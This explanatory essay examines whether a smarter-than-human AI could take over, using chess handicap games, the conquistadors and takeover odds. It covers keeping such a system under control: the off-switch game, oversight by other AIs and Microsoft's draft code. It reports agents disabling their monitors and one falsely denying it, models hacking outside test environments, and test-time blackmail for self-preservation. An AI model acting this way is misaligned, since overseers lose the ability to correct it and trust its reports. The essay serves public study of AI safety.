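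In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design. They also think human ability depends more on tools than on biology, so people who use AI become more capable as it improves. They therefore compare AI with people who use it, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

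The distinction between capability and power is useful because a machine could be brilliant and still depend on people for everything it did. But people may choose to give machines power. A company that lets an AI negotiate its contracts may do better than one that makes its staff approve every step, and the same could be true of armies. People working with AI can match an AI working alone only if their AI is about as capable and actually helps them.

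### What no intelligence can predict

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suspect that teams of good forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible use of the available information.

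Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, a government has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 60 percent will score 0.22 on average. A perfect forecaster will say 70 percent and average 0.21, which no one can improve on without new information, however intelligent they are.

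New information may not help much either. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings make an error about a thousand times larger. Heylighen (2026) adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that when many things in the real world affect each other, the possible outcomes multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all.

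Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting elections, so it would be odd if they were nearly as good at it as possible. *AI as Normal Technology* answers that this misses the point, since modern forecasters rely on polls, statistics and training that early humans didn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor add that extra calculation gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. Neither side's argument shows how far the best forecasters are from the limit.

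Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, a smarter party could still win. A shepherd can't predict where each sheep will wander but can get the flock into the pen by reacting to whatever the sheep do. Small advantages also add up. If you have a 52 percent chance of winning each of a thousand equal bets, you have about an 89 percent chance of finishing ahead. An AI could make money this way despite losing many bets, but if it tried to seize power it might get only one attempt, and a 52 percent chance of success would be little better than even.

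An AI's skill at persuasion may matter less than it seems, since people often help a stranger because they benefit from it. An AI could offer to pay its helpers well, and it might keep that promise.

### Experiments, factories and institutions

Finding out whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years. Factories take time to build, and the organisations that use their products can take even longer to change. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long path from a better model to a useful product, then to people who know how to use it, and finally to new laws and ways of working, with a different limit on how fast each stage can go. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

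Yudkowsky and Soares have several answers to the claim that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. According to Kraus, they think it would run simulations, learn far more than people do from existing data, design its technology with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but he doubts that it would make something like their microscopic self-copying factories easy to invent, especially for an AI that was only moderately better than people.

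The replies about institutions come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the least cautious may matter more. In July 2025 an update led Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people continued using it afterward.

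Both sides have a point, because institutions restrict some people more than others. A hospital needs approval for a new treatment, but someone building a weapon in secret won't ask for it. However, people who avoid the law find it harder to buy land, hire staff and get a large supply of electricity. An AI acting against its owners would have to choose between moving slowly with normal resources and moving quickly without them, unless it could deceive people well enough to get both speed and resources.

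### Chess without a queen

Chess offers a way to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Volunteers have trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, to start the game with pieces missing. On the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation, an international master is typically rated about 2400, a grandmaster at least 2500, and the best players in the world a little over 2800.

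In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played these programs for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes for the game plus 30 seconds a move, while the programs moved within seconds and shared two home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Everyone who beat it had a move accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by another chess program.

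People do much worse in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players and a specialist in fast chess, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when the program started without a knight, and another 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He drew a match when it started without a queen, with even less time per game.

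The table gives the approximate rating a person needs to score 50 percent. The estimates come from Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the programs, except for the knight figure for blitz, which follows from Nakamura's result.

| Program starts without | Blitz | 90-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | above any human | 2600 |
| Rook | 2900 | 2400 |
| Queen | nearly 2400 | no estimate |

A casual player would therefore lose nearly every blitz game against an opponent with no queen. But people do much better with more time. In rook games the program played about 600 points better at blitz than in Jerusalem, and a player 600 points ahead of an opponent can expect to score about 97 percent.

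The organisers then tried a version that gives up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. They offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20 to 14. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second per move made a big difference.

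These programs do so well because they exploit human mistakes. An ordinary chess program chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, which works poorly when it can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a player rated about 1100 describes beating Stockfish, one of the strongest ordinary programs, when it started without a rook, though this took about 50 games. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and one of his colleagues explain that Leela's volunteers instead trained their program on hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitate people. It learned to keep the position complicated and look for moves that people tend to miss.

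More calculation can weaken a chess program that plays people with one of its own pieces missing. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), earlier versions without a queen played best when they examined about 800 positions per move. When they examined more, they began to play like ordinary programs, which are weaker when they start with a piece missing. A new search method that keeps treating the opponent as fallible added about 150 rating points against people online. If the same holds outside chess, a machine's power over people would depend partly on how well it understood their mistakes, and it could learn a lot about those mistakes from human writing.

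Skill can't make up for every handicap. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in his life beat the chess program within nine games when it played without bishops or knights. He swapped pieces whenever he could, until the program had so few moves left that he could check them all. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that the online records probably overstate the program's strength, because people who start winning tend to move on to something harder.

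Chess also differs from real conflicts in ways that could help either side. Players can see the whole board, take turns and never receive new pieces. In a real conflict, a smarter party could hide its plans, act many times while its opponents decided what to do, and gain resources as it went. But people could also call in help, use AI of their own or refuse to play. The results do show that even a large advantage in resources does not make it safe to be careless. Most of the people in Jerusalem lost despite starting with a lead that would normally decide a game between masters.

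### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had destroyed the capital of the Aztec Empire, a city of perhaps 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue against what he considers a simplistic model, held by many people, in which nobody could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés and Pizarro were nowhere near that strong when they started.

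Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, credits the conquistadors' success to modest advantages over their opponents in technology, strategy and diplomacy. He thinks their edge in strategy and diplomacy came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. Critics reply that disease was the main cause, or that the gap in military technology was larger than he allows. The order of events helps to tell these explanations apart.

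Cortés's steel, horses and guns won him battles soon after he landed, but not the war. His early success against the Aztecs came from diplomacy. He fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and then made them his allies. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, prisoner. He did all this before smallpox reached Mexico. But technology and cunning were not enough to hold the city, and in June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out and killed hundreds of his men.

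Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. Cortés returned in 1521 with Spanish reinforcements and thirteen small ships he had ordered built to control the lake around the city. Local allies outnumbered the Spaniards in his army by perhaps fifty to one. The city fell after a siege of nearly three months. Cortés probably could not have won without the allies, and disease had badly weakened the defenders.

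In Peru, smallpox may have arrived before the Spaniards. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, possibly of the disease, and his sons fought a civil war over the succession. One of them, Atahualpa, had just won when Pizarro invited him to meet in the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby but entered the square with several thousand attendants, mostly unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them with horses, guns and steel, killed a great many and seized Atahualpa. Surprise mattered at least as much as weapons, and the civil war then made it easy for Pizarro to find allies.

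In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo recorded his expectations before reading any histories of the conquests. He guessed that steel armour had mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, and that disease had helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and setting off the civil war. He says the books didn't change his overall opinion. He argues that even if disease reduced an empire's strength by 90 percent, the invaders were still hopelessly outnumbered. For example, a ratio of one against a thousand would become one against a hundred.

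That arithmetic leaves out the damage an epidemic does to an organisation. An army that loses nine-tenths of its people at random also loses most of its officers, and the survivors may not know whose orders to follow, so it could easily be left with much less than a tenth of its strength. Kokotajlo's broader point still holds, because a small force can win if something else has thrown its opponents into disorder.

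Similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons, and only four of the men reached Mexico, eight years later. Florida had no empire whose ruler he could seize and whose subjects would then obey him. The Aztec and Inca empires were more powerful than any people in Florida, but they were easier to take over.

We have no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests are weak evidence that intelligence brings power. They are much better evidence that a group can gain power after starting with little. To apply them to AI, we have to assume that greater intelligence could replace the Spaniards' experience and weapons. Kokotajlo thinks it might. He also thinks a takeover could begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which relies on AI advisers. If that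 group won, its advisers could end up as the real rulers.

### When intelligence turns into power

A smarter party needs some resources to start with. An AI that people have connected to bank accounts, laboratories and factories already has more resources than Cortés did. One that can only answer questions has to rely on other people to get anything. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a good case for watching how people deploy AI as well as how capable it is.

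The outcome also depends on which side makes better use of time. In 1853 American warships forced Japan to open negotiations over its ports, and Japan could not stop them. But no one conquered the country in the next few decades, and by 1905 it had a modern navy that defeated Russia's. The Incas had less time. In 1536 they besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco for months and wiped out several columns of reinforcements by rolling boulders onto them in mountain passes, but by then the Spaniards had a firm hold on the coast. If an AI learned faster than people, a delay that would normally help the defender could help the AI instead.

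Secrecy gives the smarter party more attempts. Kraus notes that the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story has to get past a series of obstacles, and that people could have stopped it at each one. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps and the AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each. It will complete all ten only about 11 percent of the time. If it is clever enough to raise each chance to 95 percent, it will succeed 60 percent of the time. But it could do even better if nobody noticed its failures and it could keep trying. Even with an 11 percent chance per attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 68 percent of the time.

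Finally, much depends on whether a superintelligence's opponents are united. Kraus expects that by the time one exists, there could be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AIs would be more likely to cooperate with each other and leave people out. A company or government could also divide people by accepting a dangerous AI's help to beat a rival. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés against the Aztecs, who had surrounded them and cut off their supply of salt and cotton. After helping to defeat the Aztecs, they lived under Spanish rule for three hundred years.

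## Could humans stay in control of something smarter than themselves?

A machine that could defeat its overseers threatens their control only if it acts against them, so its motives matter as much as its abilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A very capable machine might never resist any of this.

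### Why a machine might resist

Many arguments about AI risk start from two claims that Bostrom made in *Superintelligence*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with "more or less any final goal". Russell, who traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, gives the example of a self-driving car that will go to any address. Making it a better driver won't lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. By the same reasoning, making a machine more intelligent won't lead it to adopt human values.

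The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds this hard to believe. He doubts that a program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had given it, yet not understand the trouble it was causing them. Russell replies that the program might understand the trouble and still have no reason to avoid it, if nobody had made avoiding it part of the goal. A good con artist, for example, understands how the victims will feel and cheats them anyway. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't infer from it which goals machines will have or how likely a harmful one is.

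Bostrom's other claim, instrumental convergence, is that most goals give a machine a reason to keep resources and stay switched on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, has said that AIs won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine doesn't need the instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Like Bostrom, he expects a superintelligence to have already planned for the off switch.

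How strong a machine's incentive to disable its off switch is depends on the job. Suppose it gets 100 points for finishing the job, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 90. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, its expected score rises to 99. But if the job is to translate a page in the next ten seconds, hardly anyone would have time to interrupt, so disabling the switch would lose more points than it saved. Instrumental convergence is therefore a much greater worry for machines that work for months towards ambitious goals than for machines that answer one question at a time.

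### Do language models have drives?

Heylighen rejects both of Bostrom's claims, at least for language models. An animal dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing its body. He thinks the desire to survive, compete and dominate comes from natural selection, which eliminated the animals that failed to do this. A language model has no such history, and data centre staff keep its electricity on without its help. Companies keep the models that users find helpful, so if anything they select for submissiveness. Heylighen worries more about models flattering people and encouraging their delusions than about models trying to rule them.

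He also thinks language models learn knowledge and values together, from the same human writing. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing people have written would make that a plausible next step. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider an endless list of possible obstacles. It might replace wooden parts with metal to keep out termites, then replace the metal with concrete to avoid rust, then have to deal with concrete rot.

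This last argument shows only that no machine can plan perfectly. Chess programs can't either, but they still beat every human. People pursue money and influence without listing everything that could go wrong, and a machine could do the same.

Heylighen's argument about drives is better. If a model's goals come only from its users, it has no lasting ambitions of its own to protect. But Russell's argument applies to any system with a goal and enough foresight to notice what stands in the way, even if it has no drives of its own, and users can supply a goal that takes months. Heylighen partly accepts this. He gives the example of a model that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with, though he expects training to prevent anything so obviously wrong.

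If Heylighen is right, misbehaving models should mostly be overdoing the tasks people gave them, but if he is wrong, some should be pursuing aims nobody gave them.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model did this to get the answers to a benchmark test. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had found three cases in which its own models hacked into other organisations during testing.

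Anthropic concluded that its models had behaved badly but within narrow limits. They kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, though in some cases they tried to abandon the task. Each worked alone and did not try to hide the evidence. But when Anthropic altered the record of one case to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

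The same month, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model seems very unlikely to have had any interest in the case.

In October, two OpenAI agents doing routine programming work weakened systems that watch for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. The other removed a monitor from a program it was moving, then falsely told its user that it hadn't. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no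 satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Most of this fits Heylighen's account. The agents were trying to finish what people had asked them to do, and nobody has found a plan that went beyond that. The false denial fits less well because it didn't help the user, though the agent may have made a mistake in describing its work.

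Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence against Heylighen's view. Anthropic describes cases in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence the result of an evaluation. In earlier tests, Claude resorted to blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Heylighen may therefore be right that models absorb values from human writing but too optimistic about what they absorb, because that writing includes many stories about scheming robots.

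A model that imitates a self-preserving machine well enough would be as hard to switch off as one with a real instinct to survive. But a habit learned from stories may be easier to remove. Anthropic says its newer models no longer show the behaviour.

This is good evidence that capable agents will override restrictions to finish ordinary tasks, which is close to what Russell predicted, but it is not evidence that a machine has formed a long-term ambition to take control. Even if Heylighen is right about where a model's goals come from, people could still lose control of a much more capable model that overrode their safeguards to finish its work.

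### Patients, shareholders and voters

People often control others who know far more than they do. A patient can refuse an operation, shareholders can replace a chief executive, and voters can dismiss a government full of experts. In each case, the people in charge can judge at least some of the results without understanding how the experts produced them. A patient can tell whether a new hip hurts, and a voter knows when prices have doubled.

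Some results are too hard to judge from a single case. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. Parents knew the operations were dangerous, so a death didn't show them that anything was wrong. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, noticed the pattern and collected figures, but the hospital took years to stop the operations. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical hospital. The parents needed another expert who could compare many cases and was willing to report what he found.

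Having a second expert check the first isn't enough if the second has the wrong incentives. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its managers reported profits that didn't exist. Shareholders relied on the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to check the figures, but Enron was also paying Andersen millions of dollars a year for consulting, and Andersen approved the accounts.

Experts also depend on the people they serve. A surgeon needs a salary and a licence, and can go to prison. Her greater ability covers only one field, so she relies on other experts, such as dentists. She also shares most of her patients' basic aims without having to be taught them. A machine can't be counted on to share those aims, and the threat of prison may do little to deter it. But it needs electricity and computers, so people have some power over it as long as they run the power stations.

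Of the ways people supervise one another, checking results carries over best to a machine smarter than they are. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, people who could not have found the proof themselves could still verify it with a proof-checking program. No program can check a plan to reform a health service in the same way. People might have to wait years for the results, and then argue about what had caused them.

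People can also use AI to check AI, much as patients ask a second doctor to check the first one's advice, and they may have little choice. Anthropic found its three hacking incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A person spending ten minutes on each would need nearly 12 years of full-time work. Checking a random 1 percent would take about six weeks. If each incident happened in a single run, that sample would have only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. A researcher quoted by Axios also thinks people can't realistically monitor AI agents without more AI.

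Like Andersen, though, the AI doing the checking may not be independent. Two copies of a model will probably miss the same mistakes and might even cooperate. Checking is also harder if a model's reasoning is hidden. GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though OpenAI says this wasn't intentional. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, told Axios that people's lack of insight into how models reason is "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face".

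### Can control last forever?

LeCun is optimistic about using AI to defend against AI. He expects everyone to have an assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks new methods will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanently controlling a superintelligence is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. In his view, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system kept changing itself.

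Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments that LeCun, Yampolskiy and other guests made on a popular podcast. They found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks of security as a long contest in which each side responds to the other, while Yampolskiy thinks people may not get a second chance.

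Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of losing control for good, people have only about a 37 percent chance of keeping it for a century. But even an imperfect system could do much better if the risk kept falling. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2 percent. Permanent control would require safety methods to improve faster than the machines get harder to control. Neither man has much evidence on whether that will happen, since nobody has yet had to control a machine that was better than people at nearly everything.

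### The off-switch game

Russell blames the conflict of aims on badly specified objectives. In *If We Succeed*, he proposes that machines should instead pursue whatever people want, while being uncertain what that is. They would learn what people want from what they do, say and allow. An attempt to switch a machine off would be useful information, because it would suggest that the machine was about to do something people didn't want.

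In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this idea as a simple game. A machine can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's only goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the human.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. If the machine simply acts, the expected value is

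0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0

If it waits for a human who always knows which case applies, the human will allow the good action and prevent the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, so nobody has to force it to or give it a separate rule about obedience.

The result changes when the machine is more confident and the human makes mistakes. Suppose the machine is 95 percent sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong decision 30 percent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Acting is now worth

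0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−15) = 8.75

If the machine waits, the human will allow a good action 70 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time:

0.95 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.3 × (−15) ≈ 6.4

A machine that wants only what is best for the human will now go ahead without asking. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would still be better, at 9.5. The table shows how rarely the human must be wrong for waiting to be better.

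| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% of the time |
| 80% | 27% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

A machine smarter than people is likely to be confident more often and to have good reason to think that people make mistakes. The machines that would be hardest to stop by other means therefore have the least incentive to defer to people.

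If the machine's confidence is justified, acting without waiting for a human may be fine, since people get what they want more often. The danger is that the machine may be overconfident. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that such actions are good, but only 60 percent of them are. Acting is then worth 0 on average, while waiting for the same error-prone human is worth 2.4. But the machine estimates that acting is worth 8.75 and waiting 6.4, so it acts without waiting, and people can't use the off switch to correct the error.

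However, a machine's uncertainty about facts may not shrink at the same rate as its uncertainty about what people want. Russell points out that human preferences are in humans, not in the machine. A machine could know more chemistry than any chemist and still not know whether you would rather live near your parents or take a better job. It might have reason to keep asking about such preferences long after it stopped needing advice on chemistry, though it could also become very good at predicting the answers.

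Russell lists other difficulties. People don't always act on their preferences, so a machine that assumed they did might watch someone lose at chess and conclude they wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. When people want different things, somebody has to decide whose wishes count.

Russell's proposal gives a well-meaning machine a good reason to listen to people. Its biggest limitation is that the game assumes the machine already cares about the human's welfare and nothing else. A machine with a fixed goal of its own would use what it learned about people only to predict what they would do. Nobody knows how to train a language model so that it reliably has the motive the game assumes, and Russell says each area of AI research would have to be rebuilt on this new foundation.

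### Handing over decisions

People could also lose control by handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, even if no machine resisted them. Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might gain control because people came to depend on them. Russell compares the result to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people rely on a machine for everything. He thinks well-designed machines might refuse to do so much for people, to keep them capable. But effort is tiring, so people may choose machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them.

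*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control gradually, without any single AI seeking power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and strikes and boycotts would be less effective. Changes in one area would also affect others. For example, companies that employed almost nobody could use their wealth to obtain laws that suited them.

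People could give up control through steps that each look sensible to them. Suppose a machine makes the right choice in 95 percent of yes-or-no decisions and a human manager in 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree 14 percent of the time, and the machine will be right in about two-thirds of those cases. If it improves to 99 percent, it will be right in more than nine-tenths of them. A manager who can only accept or reject the machine's choice will get the best results by always accepting it, so she will have no good reason to use her veto.

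However, the manager can do better if she has time to investigate. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time, nine-tenths of its mistakes are in cases where she disagrees with it. Those cases make up 14 percent of the decisions, and she could catch most of its errors by looking closely at them. People can therefore be useful in supervising a machine that is better than they are, but they have to form their own opinions before they see its answer, and keep the skills to do so.

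Those skills may fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

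One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that handing over a task isn't the same as giving up control. People stopped doing long division by hand without giving up control to calculators. If AI systems do what their users want, people can also ask them for warnings, advice and help in defending their interests. This is a good reply where people can take the decision back. But that gets harder once a company has dismissed the staff who knew how to make the decision, or when its competitors would win contracts while it waited for a human to approve each step.

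Countries with oil are a rough comparison. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs less from its taxpayers, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. If AI resembles oil, much will depend on what rights and institutions people have before AI replaces their work. The comparison may be too hopeful, since Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

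Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect more and more jobs to consist of directing AI, would probably doubt that people will become so unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues, who don't claim this is inevitable, argue that people can't rely on institutions to protect them automatically, because some of the pressures that protected people in the past could disappear.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of principles for the models it builds itself. The company expects superintelligent systems to surpass people at most tasks in the next decade, and describes containing, controlling and aligning them as "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell,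 2026) reports that the draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control.

Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Unlike Russell's machine, which lets people switch it off when it calculates that this is best for them, Microsoft's models should allow shutdown whatever they calculate.

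Suppose the machine in the off-switch game is 95 percent sure that its action is good. If that confidence is justified, a rule making it wait for the error-prone human loses about 2.3 points. If only 60 percent of its actions are really good, the rule saves 2.4. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if the machine is overconfident at least about half the time. But if a bad action loses 50 points instead of 15, the rule loses 1.1 points when the machine's confidence is justified and saves 12.2 when it is overconfident, so it is worthwhile if the machine is overconfident at least one time in twelve. Ranking control above capability makes most sense where mistakes would be very harmful, including any that people couldn't undo.

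A rule also has to work when the model itself decides whether the rule applies. OpenAI's two agents considered preserving their monitoring and then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. A model trained on Microsoft's principles could make the same mistake while judging that it was following them. Companies may also be tempted to relax a rule that makes their models fail at tasks a competitor's model completes.

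The draft does less to address a gradual loss of control. People can take back control from a model that always accepts shutdown, but only if someone notices that they should and they can still do the work without the model. No one can yet test how well the principles work in practice. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published the draft. It plans to revise the principles after a public consultation and use the new version to guide its models from 2027.

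## How could humans and a smarter intelligence share the world?

People don't have to control a smarter intelligence to survive alongside it. Gorillas have no control over what humans do, yet one kind of gorilla is doing better than it has for decades. Neanderthals went extinct even though they were far closer to modern humans in ability than gorillas are.

### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped with Neanderthals there for at least 5,000 years. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, though Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?* puts the overlap at 2,600 to 7,000 years and their disappearance as late as 34,000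 years ago. The two groups also had children together, between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago according to Sümer and colleagues, or between 43,500 and 50,500 years ago according to another study described by the magazine Cosmos. Today, 2 to 3 percent of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals.

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, which can be combined:

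- Neanderthal populations were too small and isolated to last.
- The climate changed too much for them, or modern humans brought new diseases.
- Modern humans outcompeted them through better hunting, a broader diet, or superior thinking and social organisation.
- Modern humans absorbed them by interbreeding.

Small populations can die out without a dramatic cause. Live Science quotes an estimate that a 1.5 percent fall in Neanderthal infant survival could have led to extinction within 2,000 years. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports DNA evidence that the parents of 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before the extinction were almost never first cousins or closer relatives, though many researchers had also blamed inbreeding.

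Absorption doesn't require violence either. Suppose half a percent of the parents in each generation of a Neanderthal group are newcomers from a much larger population of modern humans. After 600 generations, or about 15,000 years, only 5 percent of the group's ancestry will be Neanderthal. In Amadei and colleagues' more detailed model, absorption takes 10,000 to 30,000 years. This is longer than Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe, so absorption can explain the whole disappearance only if mixing began much earlier elsewhere, and there is some genetic evidence that it did.

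Nobody has shown that modern humans killed Neanderthals in large numbers, or that they outlasted them by being more intelligent. Some laboratory studies suggest that modern human brains have better-connected neurons, but it isn't clear what difference this made to survival. Early groups of modern humans could die out too. Sümer and colleagues studied one from Germany and the Czech Republic that numbered only about 300 and left no known descendants.

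The Neanderthals' fate suggests that a group can disappear even if its neighbours mean it no harm. But Neanderthals and modern humans lived off the same land and could have children together, whereas AI needs electricity rather than food and can't absorb us by interbreeding. Most importantly, humans design AI, while neither Neanderthals nor modern humans designed the other.

### Mountain gorillas

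In the 1980s there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The latest complete counts, given in Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population*, found 604 in the Virunga Mountains and 459 in and around Bwindi, a forest in Uganda, for a total of 1,063. A new census is nearly finished. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quotes a Ugandan official who says the preliminary data show further growth.

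The gorillas recovered because some people worked hard to protect them. Vets treat sick gorillas, three countries coordinate their patrols, and villages near the parks receive a share of what tourists pay. Smithsonian Magazine reports that more than 175 rangers in one Congolese park lost their lives over 20 years.

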